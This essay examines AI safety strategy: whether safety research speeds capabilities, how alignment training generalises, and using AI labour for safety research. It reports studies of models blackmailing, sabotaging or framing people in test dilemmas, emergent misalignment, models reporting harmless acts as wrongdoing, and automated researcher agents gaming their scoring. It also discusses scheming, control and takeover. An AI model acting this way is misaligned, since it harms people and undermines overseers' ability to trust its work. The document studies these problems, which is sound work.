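A low correlation doesn't rule out a side effect either. In the example, resistance to jailbreaks is uncorrelated with capability. But if the team improved it by training a model to reason at length about every request, the model might also reason better about everything else. The side effect depends on the method, which a correlation across finished models doesn't measure.

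A high correlation does suggest that the safety benefit may be smaller than it looks. If larger models will make fewer false claims anyway, the team's work only makes that improvement come sooner. Ren and colleagues drew this conclusion and advised safety researchers to prefer problems that scaling won't solve. By that standard sycophancy was a good choice, since it got worse in more capable models. The method is therefore a reasonable check on a project's benefit, but it isn't enough on its own to enforce the 2022 rule against advancing capabilities in the name of safety.

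### Training on one skill and testing others

Researchers can find out what effects a type of training has by training a copy of a model on a single domain and comparing the copy with the original on other domains.

*Logic-RL*, published by Tian Xie and colleagues in February 2025, used reinforcement learning to reward a model with 7 billion parameters for solving logic puzzles. In each puzzle, the model has to work out from what islanders say about each other which are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. A program wrote about 5,000 of these puzzles and checked the answers. The training included no mathematics problems, but the model's score on AIME, a hard school mathematics contest, rose by 125 percent, and its score on the easier AMC rose by 38 percent. These are relative gains, and the AIME score started low.

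The puzzles may not have taught the model general reasoning. *Spurious Rewards*, by Rulin Shao and colleagues (June 2025), found that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B from the Chinese company Alibaba, improved when it was trained on mathematics problems with random rewards. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 points when correct answers were rewarded. Models from other families mostly did not improve with random rewards. The most likely explanation is that training made the Qwen model rely more on useful methods it already had, such as working through problems in computer code.

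Xie's model also came from the Qwen2.5 family, so part of its gain in mathematics may have had little to do with the logic puzzles. A fair comparison would need another copy of the model given the same amount of training with random rewards. This matters for externalities because, if the model already had the mathematical skill, other developers could easily bring it out in some other way, and the puzzle training would have little counterfactual effect.

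Training on mathematics has given mixed results. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (July 2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 open reasoning-tuned models on mathematics, science, coding, planning and following instructions. Most of the models that did well at mathematics failed to carry the gains over to other domains.

Those models differed in many ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment, training copies of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. Some copies learned by imitating worked solutions, and these often got worse at tasks outside mathematics. Others learned by reinforcement, writing their own solutions and getting rewards for correct answers. They improved at mathematics and also did well on other tasks. Imitation changed the model's internal workings and choice of words much more than reinforcement did, which may be why it damaged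 other skills.

The domain matters as well as the method. In June 2025 Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues collected 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six domains, and tested how reinforcement learning in one domain affected the others. Models readily improved at mathematics, coding and science after training on other domains, but improved much less at logic puzzles, simulation problems and questions about tables unless they trained on those directly. The researchers attribute the difference to pretraining, which includes a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any practice at reasoning helps to bring out those skills.

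This pattern is a problem for anyone trying to improve one unusual skill alone. Coding and mathematics, which AI research uses heavily, are among the skills that gain most easily from unrelated training, but training in them may do little for the unusual skill. However, all these experiments used fairly small models from 2025. Frontier labs now train their models heavily on mathematics and code, so those models have probably already gained much of what a few thousand logic puzzles could add.

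### How far alignment training carries over

Alignment training targets how a model tends to behave, and these tendencies can also spread in unexpected ways. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

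*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied whether good behaviour spreads too, using fictional dilemmas in which Claude models could reach their goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The untreated Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time.

They first tried training the model on about 10,000 very similar dilemmas in which an assistant resisted the temptation, but this reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When they rewrote the answers so that the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and then to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much data.

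A very different dataset worked just as well with 28 times less text. In it, a user faces the dilemma and asks the assistant for advice, so the assistant never has to act. Its answers are careful and follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader set of automated tests than the models trained on dilemmas close to the original ones. But when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit the constitution, the misbehaviour rate went back up to 19 percent.

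In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well cut its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In related tests, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Harmlessness training also carried over better when the conversations included descriptions of software tools, even though the model had no use for the tools.

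Training a model on dilemmas like those in the test made a good score weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. Kutasov and colleagues also don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

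Earlier training can change what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave them all identical alignment training. The models ended up with different values depending on the documents.

These successes came from choosing data carefully and testing many versions. Lindsey (December 2026) was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reporting that in Anthropic's experience alignment training often generalises poorly and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow settings. That fits the weak results from direct training better than the strong results from advice and stories. Taken together, the evidence suggests that alignment training can generalise broadly, but developers can't yet rely on it to do so.

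None of this measures whether alignment training makes models more capable. The closest test is in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. They had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy, in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The best methods worked on all ten, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen. According to Anthropic, they closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model's score on deception and a perfect score. Methods tuned to a single benchmark didn't generalise, so the agents had to improve results on three to five at once.

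Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's scores in general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. This shows that alignment training need not reduce capability much. But they checked only for losses, so a method that made the model much more capable would have passed. Researchers looking for an externality would have to report gains as well, preferably on coding and research tasks.

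### Holding one skill back

Anthropic has tried to separate skills in the other direction, by improving a model's general capabilities while limiting its ability to do AI research. In its launch post for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, Anthropic wrote that it took steps during training to limit the skills "that could most directly accelerate AI development" (quoted in Breunig, 2026, *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*). The new models perform at about the level of Claude Opus 5.5 in areas such as speeding up code for AI chips and improving the design of language models, although their general capabilities are higher.

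This suggests that a developer can keep some skills separate even in frontier models. But the evidence is Anthropic's own, and the skills involved are narrow and technical. A model that has improved at planning or at writing ordinary software could still speed up AI research in other ways. A safety team would also usually want to improve one skill without affecting the rest, which may be harder than stopping one skill from improving.

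The team considering option (c), the philosophy dataset, could test for this before publishing. It would train one copy of a model on the philosophical arguments and another on the same amount of unrelated text, then compare both with the original model on mathematics, coding and machine learning tasks. The 2025 experiments suggest that a copy trained to imitate good arguments would improve little at those tasks and might get worse. The gains could extend to more tasks if a lab instead used the philosophers' grades as rewards for reinforcement learning. The team could not control which method a lab used.

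## Using AI labour for safety once it exists

Carlsmith's first reply covers safety projects that involve no training, such as the neuron labelling in option (a). He argues that frontier labs will produce more and better AI labour whether or not safety researchers help them, so a safety effort can make sure that much of it goes to safety without changing when it arrives.

Suppose a lab can run AI labour equal to 100,000 skilled people. If it devotes 0.1 percent of that labour to safety, it gets 100 worker-years of safety research in a year. If it devotes 20 percent, it gets 20,000, so one month at the higher share yields more research (1,667 worker-years) than ten years at the lower share (1,000). These figures overstate the advantage of the higher share, because some experiments take months however many workers there are, and the ten-thousandth worker probably adds less than the tenth. But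 raising the share could clearly still advance safety research a great deal, and it doesn't require a more capable model.

To use AI labour for safety, safety groups need access to good models and money to run them. They also need tasks whose results people can check, data and software for those tasks, reviewers, and organisations ready to work this way.

### The sweet spot

Carlsmith calls the best period for this work the "AI for AI safety sweet spot". During this period, the most capable AI systems could radically improve safety research, risk evaluation or capability restraint if people manage to get that work out of them, but they have no realistic way to disempower humanity given the precautions people have taken. Because the second condition concerns ability rather than motive, the sweet spot can include AIs that would seize power given the chance, as long as security and monitoring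 leave them no way to succeed.

Better precautions can therefore extend the sweet spot, and AI labour can help to build them. The sweet spot may also start at different times for different jobs. For example, AI might be able to help governments negotiate before it can do good alignment research. Carlsmith calls the range above the sweet spot the "spicy zone", where AI systems could take over and people depend on them choosing not to. Safety work could continue there, but only if people had already learned a lot about shaping the systems' motives.

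If a developer or government can manage only a limited slowdown, the sweet spot looks like the best time for it. An earlier pause would leave researchers with weaker assistants, and a later one would leave them working with systems that could already take over. But Carlsmith doubts that the amount of restraint available is fixed, since early pauses could give governments practice and make later ones easier. He also thinks people are right to distrust a developer that races to the edge of danger and says it will stop at the last second.

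There may be no period when AI is really useful but not yet able to take over. If there is one, developers may pass through it too quickly to benefit, fail to get useful work out of the models during it, or not know that they have reached it.

The harm from a capabilities externality also depends on when it occurs relative to the sweet spot, the period when AI labour is both useful and containable. A one-off speed-up before this period moves the whole period earlier, but one during it leaves less time to use that labour.

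### Cotra's account of crunch time

Ajeya Cotra led technical AI safety grant-making at Open Philanthropy in 2024 and now works at METR. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in February 2026, she described "crunch time", the period when AI has started to automate AI R&D but people can still control it. She thought this period might last only about 12 months by default, and said she would much rather it lasted 10 or 20 years.

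Cotra's plan for crunch time is to redirect AI labour, nearly all of which would by default go into making better AI. A complete pause would cut that share to zero, but she pointed out that it could also be set anywhere in between. The rest of the labour could go to alignment research, fixing software flaws, defending against biological weapons and helping people make better collective decisions. The plan therefore also covers how people would use the time gained from a pause.

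The plan depends on several assumptions, which Cotra set out in a passage reproduced in Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*. People have to notice the period coming, and it has to last at least six months or so. If AI went from useful to vastly superhuman within weeks, nobody would have time to redirect anything. The AI also has to be good at more than AI R&D. Some protective work, such as stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment, takes too long to leave until then.

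Cotra thought the most likely reason for the plan to fail was that companies wouldn't carry it out. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable workers might assign only 100 of them to safety because of pressure to stay ahead of its rivals. When the interview was recorded in October 2025, companies said they planned to use AI for safety, but none had said what fraction of their AI labour they would redirect to it. Cotra wanted them to increase this fraction steadily as their models improved, because large corporations find sudden changes hard. She also wanted them to report how they divided both human and AI labour.

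Wiblin suggested that the law could require companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety, or that companies could agree to spend half. Cotra replied that such an agreement would probably face antitrust problems, and that regulators would struggle to decide what counts as safety research. For example, a company could have counted RLHF as either safety research or product work.

Funders would have to change too. More than 80 percent of Open Philanthropy's grant money went on salaries, according to Cotra, and in a few years most of it might need to go on model time. She suggested tracking that spending separately to see whether it grew as fast as the models improved. But a grant there usually started with a junior employee and passed through two to four levels of approval, which is a poor way to decide whether to spend a billion dollars on AI labour. Wiblin could imagine donors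 hesitating for a long time, afraid of spending $10 billion too early and having nothing left. Cotra agreed, and said the decision would be hardest if AI were excellent at technical research but still bad at grant-making, because the funder's staff wouldn't have seen its abilities in their own work.

Even a willing funder might not be able to buy the AI labour it needed. A company with a large lead could keep its best model to itself and sell a weaker one, or charge a very high price because it couldn't use the chips serving the funder to train its next model. Cotra expected the best models to remain on sale at least at the start of crunch time, since the leading companies were close together and needed the revenue. A funder could hedge against high prices by holding shares in chip makers, which would probably rise along with the cost of computing. It could also buy chips and rent them out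 until crunch time, although it would still need a developer's permission to run the latest models on them.

By spring 2026, some people thought crunch time had arrived. Cotra wrote in March that AI was already starting to meet the predictions she had made in January for the year. Nathan Labenz, who hosts Cognitive Revolution, wrote that crunch time was arguably "here now". In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development.

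### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023, well before Cotra's interview, OpenAI set up its Superalignment team and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on vast amounts of compute.

OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to 20 percent. OpenAI's leadership repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips. Most of these people said the problem got worse after Sutskever took part in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but one said the team had been short of compute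 from the start. According to Tech Brew, a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at about 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

The pledge was also vague. One source told Kahn that the team never learned how OpenAI meant to count the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little for three years and a large amount in the fourth. Because OpenAI promised a share of the compute it had already secured, the pledge would have shrunk relative to the company's total compute as that total grew. If OpenAI's compute had tripled every year and the team had received its 20 percent in four equal parts, its share of the total would have been 5 percent in the first year, 1.7 percent in the second, 0.6 percent in the third and 0.2 percent in the fourth.

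OpenAI later said it was keeping the commitment, and that the commitment covered safety work across the whole company, though the original announcement had presented it as compute for the new team. A company that defines safety broadly enough could meet a 20 percent target without changing anything, for instance by counting the training that makes its chatbot polite.

The best-known promises since then have been about other things. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, with offices, badges and company laptops, and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the voluntary safety commitments that six US companies made in a White House accord later that month. Evaluators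 inside a company could check how it divides its compute, which would make a numerical pledge much easier to enforce, but giving them access doesn't commit the company to any particular share.

### Experiments with AI safety researchers

The more reliably people can judge research, the more of it they can safely hand to AI. Carlsmith is most optimistic about alignment research that people can test by experiment, especially where success can be measured numerically. Reviewers can consider both the work itself and how far they trust whoever produced it. A code reviewer may catch a colleague's honest mistakes but miss a bug hidden on purpose. Evidence about motives therefore matters too, and it is harder to get for AI systems than for human colleagues.

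*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken et al., Anthropic, July 2025) tested whether AI agents could find hidden faults in other models. One target was a model Anthropic had secretly trained to seek high scores from the reward models used in RLHF. In an earlier exercise, three of four teams of human researchers had worked out what was wrong with it. A single AI agent succeeded only 10 to 13 percent of the time. When another agent combined the findings of many investigations, the success rate rose to 42 percent.

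Running more investigators helps only if something can pick out the right answer. If each attempt had a 13 percent chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 75 percent of the time. The agent combining the findings would then have to recognise a successful attempt.

Anthropic released a related tool, Petri, in October 2025. One model plays the users and simulates the software tools, while another grades how the tested model behaved. In a trial on 14 frontier models with 111 scenarios, some models tried to report plainly harmless acts as wrongdoing, such as putting sugar in sweets. People had to read the transcripts to recognise how misplaced these reports were.

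The clearest test of AI agents as researchers was Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* in April 2026. It focused on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, a problem that OpenAI's Superalignment team introduced in December 2023. The problem stands in for the future one of humans supervising AI that is smarter than they are. A researcher trains the strong model on the weak model's imperfect answers and measures how much of the performance gap between them the training recovers. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

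1. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning the best existing methods and reached a score of 0.23.
2. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem, each from a different starting idea. They could write code, run training experiments, share findings and submit methods to a server that returned a score.
3. After five days and about 800 hours of combined work, they reached 0.97. The whole effort cost about $18,000, or $22 for each hour of an agent's work.
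4. The researchers tried the agents' best method on new tasks. It scored 0.94 in mathematics but only 0.47 in coding. When they applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, it made no statistically significant difference.

The agents also cheated. On some mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, which made the weak teacher irrelevant. On a coding task, another ran the code to get the correct answers. The researchers disqualified these results.

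So current agents can cheaply do useful alignment research when a computer can score the results. People still chose the problem, designed the score, caught the cheating and tested how far the method generalised. Chen and colleagues' agents ran into a similar limit when they tuned methods to a single benchmark. A lab that gave 20 percent of its AI labour to safety would therefore need many more good problems and more people to examine the answers. Carlsmith warned about such shortages because alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work and few experts to judge new work.

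### A budget for option (a)

The safety team's neuron labels are an easier case, because researchers already know how to produce and check them. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activity and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. It then used only the description to predict the neuron's activity, and the researchers compared the predictions with the real activity. Most of the labels were poor, and only about 1,000 neurons got one that scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

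Suppose the team wants to label 100,000 neurons with a much better model. To label each neuron and test the label, the model reads 8,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and writes 1,000. The developer charges $5 for a million tokens read and $25 for a million written, so each neuron costs 4 cents for reading and 2.5 cents for writing. The team allows for three passes because it will find mistakes in the instructions after the first. People's time costs $100 an hour. All these figures are invented.

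| Item | What the team pays for | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model time | Three passes over 100,000 neurons at 6.5 cents each | $19,500 |
| Chips | Recording when each neuron is active | $5,500 |
| Software | 1,000 hours of engineering | $100,000 |
| Human review | 2,000 labels at 15 minutes each | $50,000 |
| Total | | $175,000 |

If people wrote the labels at 15 minutes each, the job would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work for one person, and cost $2.5 million. The AI version costs 7 percent as much, and only a ninth of that pays for model time.

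For a job 100 times larger, the team could use the same software and review the same number of labels. The job would cost about $2.65 million, with nearly three quarters of that spent on model time. Cotra told funders to expect this change in spending.

The review gives the team a good estimate of how common ordinary mistakes are. If 80 percent of the 2,000 sampled labels are right, the true figure for all 100,000 is probably within two percentage points of that. The review is much worse at catching sabotage. If the model had deliberately mislabelled 50 neurons that mattered for safety, there would be a 36 percent chance that the sample included none of them. To rule out sabotage, the team would need other evidence, such as labels from an unrelated model or experiments that switch particular neurons off.

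### Side effects of the first reply

The team's purchase would give the developer $19,500. If the developer put half of that into capability research, on which it already spends $10 billion a year, the extra $9,750 would pay for about 31 seconds of that research. Even the job 100 times larger would pay for less than an hour. The effect is negligible for a project like option (a), though purchases could matter more if many safety groups made them or if investors treated the revenue as a sign of growing demand.

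When chips are scarce, a purchase may slow capability research for a while, since the developer can't use the same chip for both safety and capability research. The effect is more direct if a lab's managers move a fifth of their AI labour from capability research to alignment, because capability research loses that labour immediately. Cotra's hedge could instead speed up capability research, since a funder that buys chips and rents them out until crunch time adds to the supply of computing, and some of its customers may use it to build better models.

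Software is a bigger concern. The system Anthropic built for its automated researchers let agents propose methods, run experiments and see a score. With a different score, the same system could search for ways to train more capable models. Lessons about organising the agents, such as giving each one a different starting idea, would carry over too. Labs have strong reasons to build such systems anyway, so a small safety group that wrote one for its own use would probably change little. It could do more harm by publishing an unusually good one, but it can avoid that by publishing only its findings. Option (a)'s software, which mostly sends passages to a model and collects labels, would be of little use to a capability researcher.

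The methods for checking AI work overlap most with capability research. Companies want AI to do jobs that are hard to grade, such as designing products or planning a business, so a better way to supervise alignment research would also help them automate those jobs. Carlsmith acknowledges that this might raise concerns about capabilities externalities, but he finds it somewhat comforting, because companies will work hard on the problem without help from safety researchers. A safety group's contribution therefore does less harm. It also does less good, unless the group works on checks that companies have less reason to develop, such as ways to detect deliberate sabotage.

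Successful projects also show what AI can do. A report that nine agents beat two researchers at a cost of $18,000 could persuade a company to automate more of its own research. Frontier labs hardly need persuading, since they can run such tests themselves, but smaller developers and investors might learn from the result.

A safety group may also discover how to get more work out of an existing model. If its method made the model ten times more productive, everyone else who used the model would want it. Carlsmith admits that the line between a model's capability and people's success in drawing it out can be blurry. So the first reply works best for projects that apply known methods to safety problems, and less well for those that must first invent better ways of using AI.

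### Whether it is too early

Another worry on Carlsmith's list is that people might struggle to automate safety work with models that are too weak, when they could have waited for the next model and done it far more efficiently. He agrees that this is a danger, but doesn't say how researchers should divide their time between doing safety work and preparing to automate it.

Waiting would save little for option (a). If prices halved within a year, the team would save $9,750, less than 6 percent of its budget, but would have no labels in the meantime. If a better model came out, the team could rerun the job with the same software and pay only for model time and another review. Waiting makes more sense when most of the work is fixing the current model's weaknesses, such as writing elaborate instructions to stop it from losing track of a long task. Access agreements and test problems with known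 answers stay useful longer. Cotra advised continuing to test whether AI can do each kind of work, and being ready to spend much more when it can.

### Whether AI labour can be safe enough to use

Waiting for better models won't satisfy the critics who want radical progress on alignment first. Carlsmith quotes Connor Leahy and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that plans to align AI step by step with AI's help have an "ordering error". They argue that the alignment problem gets solved somewhere in such a plan, but nobody explains how, except to say that AI systems that aren't yet aligned will help.

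A misaligned AI would have a reason to do alignment research badly. Cotra thinks this applies just as much to other protective work, since an AI that might one day want to threaten people with a biological weapon would also have a reason to weaken their defences against one.

Carlsmith replies that the AI doing the research only has to match the best human experts, so making it safe should be no harder than making a superintelligence safe. Anyone who thinks people could make a superintelligence safe without AI should therefore think they could make this system safe too. He also thinks that the first systems able to do this work may not be plotting against anyone. In April 2025, he thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were doing so. If later models did plot, researchers might be able to detect and prevent it. Failing that, they could still use the models, but only for work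 that they can check very thoroughly. Carlsmith calls this last option scary and would accept it only temporarily.

This answer works well for research like the neuron labels, where an error does limited damage and people can test the results in several ways. It is weaker for research whose flaws might show up only after a lab has relied on it to deploy a powerful system. Anthropic's agents cheated on a small problem with a clear score, and people caught them partly because the problem was small. The critics may therefore be right about the most important alignment research, but not about all of it.

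If they are right, buying much more AI labour for that research would add little safety relative to its side effects. But the cheaper, checkable work could still help show that they are right. Carlsmith points out that automated experiments can produce evidence of danger, which could persuade governments and companies to slow down.

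## Whether capability research or safety research is automated first

Buying AI labour for safety works only if AI becomes good at safety research soon enough. A forecast on the Effective Altruism Forum describes two scenarios. In one, AI makes capability research ten times faster in 2030 but doesn't do the same for safety research until 2032, so safety falls far behind. In the other, safety research speeds up first, and researchers solve the main problems before anyone builds the models that would make them urgent. The forecaster thinks capability research is more likely to speed up first.

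### A forecast for ten research areas

The forecast predicts the order in which AI will make five areas of safety research and five of capability research ten times faster than they are with current tools. The forecaster rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher ratings for work that AI could speed up more easily. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT also rated the areas, and the forecaster averaged all the ratings, giving the human ones five thirds of the weight of the AI ones.

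This table shows the weights, the ratings for interpretability, and the average ratings for the two groups:

| Factor | Weight | Interpretability | Safety average | Capability average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 7.62 | 5.52 | 5.57 |
| Routine engineering rather than new insight | 1.5 | 4.56 | 4.94 | 7.09 |
| Plenty of papers and code to learn from | 0.2 | 4.88 | 3.25 | 6.80 |
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.88 | 3.43 | 7.50 |
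| Limited by labour rather than compute | 2.5 | 7.88 | 8.07 | 4.45 |
| Little risk of sabotage by scheming AI | 0.4 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 8.60 |
| Strong commercial incentive to automate | 0.5 | 3.88 | 3.95 | 9.13 |

A scheming AI, which hides its real aims from the people overseeing it, would have more reason to sabotage alignment research than capability research.

An area's score is the weighted average of its ratings, where the weights sum to 8.6. For interpretability, the weighted ratings are 7.62, 6.84, 0.98, 9.70, 19.70, 0.80 and 1.94, which add up to 47.58 and give a score of 5.53. The five safety areas average 5.21 and the five capability areas 6.45, a gap of 1.24.

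The last two factors are about what AI systems want and what companies want, and not about whether AI could do the work. Leaving them out reduces the sum of the weights to 7.7 and gives the scores in the last column here:

| Area | Group | All seven factors | Without scheming and incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding (software that lets a model plan and use tools) | Capability | 7.35 | 7.17 |
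| Efficiency of training and running models | Capability | 7.09 | 6.86 |
| Making and selecting training data | Capability | 6.22 | 5.89 |
| Post-training (all training after the initial stage) | Capability | 6.21 | 5.96 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 5.93 | 6.22 |
| AI control (preventing harm even from a model that intends it) | Safety | 5.78 | 6.10 |
| Interpretability | Safety | 5.53 | 5.82 |
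| Better pretraining methods | Capability | 5.37 | 4.92 |
| Scalable oversight | Safety | 4.76 | 5.00 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 4.04 | 4.34 |
| **Average** | Safety | 5.21 | 5.50 |
| **Average** | Capability | 6.45 | 6.16 |

The gap shrinks to 0.66, and two safety areas, dangerous-capability tests and AI control, overtake post-training and training data. Nearly half of the original gap therefore comes from sabotage and commercial incentives. Both could matter a great deal in practice, but people can change them.

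A commenter objected to treating scheming as one factor among several. The commenter thought alignment research could keep pace with capability research if AI systems don't scheme. The forecaster agreed that a better model would separate the case where AI systems scheme from the case where they don't, and halved the weight on scheming.

Two factors that nearly cancel out account for most of the remaining disagreement. Clear feedback contributes 1.18 points to the original gap in favour of capability research, while the compute factor subtracts 1.05. The gap would have been only 0.08 if the forecaster had left out feedback, and 3.23 if they had left out compute.

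The forecaster spent about a week on the project and warns that the conclusions are sensitive to the weights, which are uncertain. The forecast also does not account for how easily researchers can split up the work, where human work would still slow progress, or what happens when AI automates only part of a job. A large enough advance in AI could also speed up all ten areas at nearly the same time, in which case the order would hardly matter.

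### Whether capability research is easier to check

Someone trying to make training cheaper can train one model the old way and another the new way, then compare costs and test scores. An AI agent can repeat this thousands of times without asking anyone whether an idea was good. Honesty training has no such simple test, since a model that seems more honest may only have become better at hiding its lies.

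The commenter who questioned the scheming factor argued that capability research will lose some of this advantage. Today's models do tasks that take minutes or hours, so researchers can test them quickly. Once models can do most week-long tasks, the obvious way to test whether a new training method has improved them is to set harder tasks and wait at least a week. Capability researchers would have to speed up these tests or find a quicker substitute.

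Safety researchers have never had an obvious test of that kind. To learn for certain whether a model would seize power, they would have to give it enough power to do so and watch. They rely on substitutes, such as looking for signs of deception in short conversations, and many of these take minutes or hours. So AI that handles short tasks well but fails at month-long ones might still be useful for much of alignment research.

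The commenter made exceptions for two of the five capability areas. Efficiency research tries to lower the cost of a model while keeping its abilities fixed, so it needs no new tests of ability. Pretraining already has a good, easily computed measure, which is how well a model predicts the next word.

With scheming and incentives left out, the capability and safety areas would tie if the average feedback rating for the capability areas fell from 7.5 to about 5.5. If only the three areas without an exception changed, their average would have to fall from about 7 to 3.6, nearly as low as the safety average. Companies will spend heavily to prevent a drop that large, so the objection narrows the gap but probably doesn't reverse it.

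Another commenter suggested adding a factor for work where quantity matters more than quality. A thousand examples of an attacker hiding a flaw in code would help AI control research even if most would fool only an amateur, whereas a thousand mediocre ideas for improving pretraining may be worth little. The forecaster agreed and thought dangerous-capability tests would benefit too.

### The safety tax

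Owen Cotton-Barratt, who co-wrote Forethought's essay on AI tools, has analysed how the order of automation affects what he calls the safety tax, the effort needed to stay safe. The tax depends on how much safety work a new level of capability requires and how much of that work each unit of effort produces. Progress in most technologies doesn't change the productivity of that effort much. For example, better solar panels don't help anyone do research on solar panels. Better AI, however, can help with both capability and safety research.

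Suppose that building the next model takes 10 units of capability work and that making it safe takes 5 units of safety work. At first, one unit of effort produces one unit of either, so safety needs a third of the total effort. Automation then changes how much each unit of effort produces:

| Speed-up from AI | Effort for capability | Effort for safety | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 | 33% |
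| Capability 10×, safety 2× | 1 | 2.5 | 71% |
| Capability 2×, safety 10× | 5 | 0.5 | 9% |

If capability research were automated first, a developer that would willingly spend a third of its effort on safety might refuse to spend the 71 percent needed, especially with rivals close behind. If safety research were automated first, a developer that cared much less about safety could still do enough. Speeding up both equally would keep the share needed for safety at a third but give everyone less time to notice mistakes.

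Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to be highest when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. Systems about as capable as people would struggle to build an independent power base or run their own secret AI lab. By the time strong superintelligence arrives, earlier systems will probably have worked out much of the theory of alignment. Between those points, the systems are already very dangerous, and this is when automation is most likely to be much further along in some fields than in others.

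He gives two reasons to expect capability research to be ahead in that middle period. It is easier to measure, and it probably needs less of the philosophical judgement that helps researchers recognise a safe direction. He suspects that the measurement advantage is temporary, because an AI with a deep enough understanding of safety could judge the work without a simple score. But such an AI would arrive too late for the period he worries about most.

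AI that helped labs or governments agree on limits would also make a high tax easier to bear, because each could devote more effort to safety without falling behind. Cotton-Barratt offers all of this tentatively, and the example above uses invented numbers. But it is hard to dispute that the ratio between the two speed-ups is what matters, and that a large speed-up of capability research is bad unless safety research gets one too.

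### How much AI has sped up capability research

There is now good evidence of such a speed-up at one company. Staff of METR, an evaluation group, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

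The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included, perhaps because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

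According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the current acceleration, and tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also reported no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

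Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the pace of researchers' work. Cotra (2026) worked through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, although she had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence.

1. Capability grows through more training compute and through better methods. If each supplied half of the growth before, methods would now have to supply three times as much to double the total, since compute is growing at its old pace. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
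2. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so two to three times the output needs four to nine times the labour.
3. Researchers also use up the easy ideas faster. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now multiplies researchers' labour by about ten. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve.

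In the same simple model, ten times the labour makes research 3.2 times as fast if labour and compute matter equally, but 6.3 times as fast if labour has four fifths of the weight. In the ten-area forecast, safety research is far less limited by compute than capability research. This suggests that safety research would speed up more if AI were equally good at both kinds of work and labs used it equally for both.

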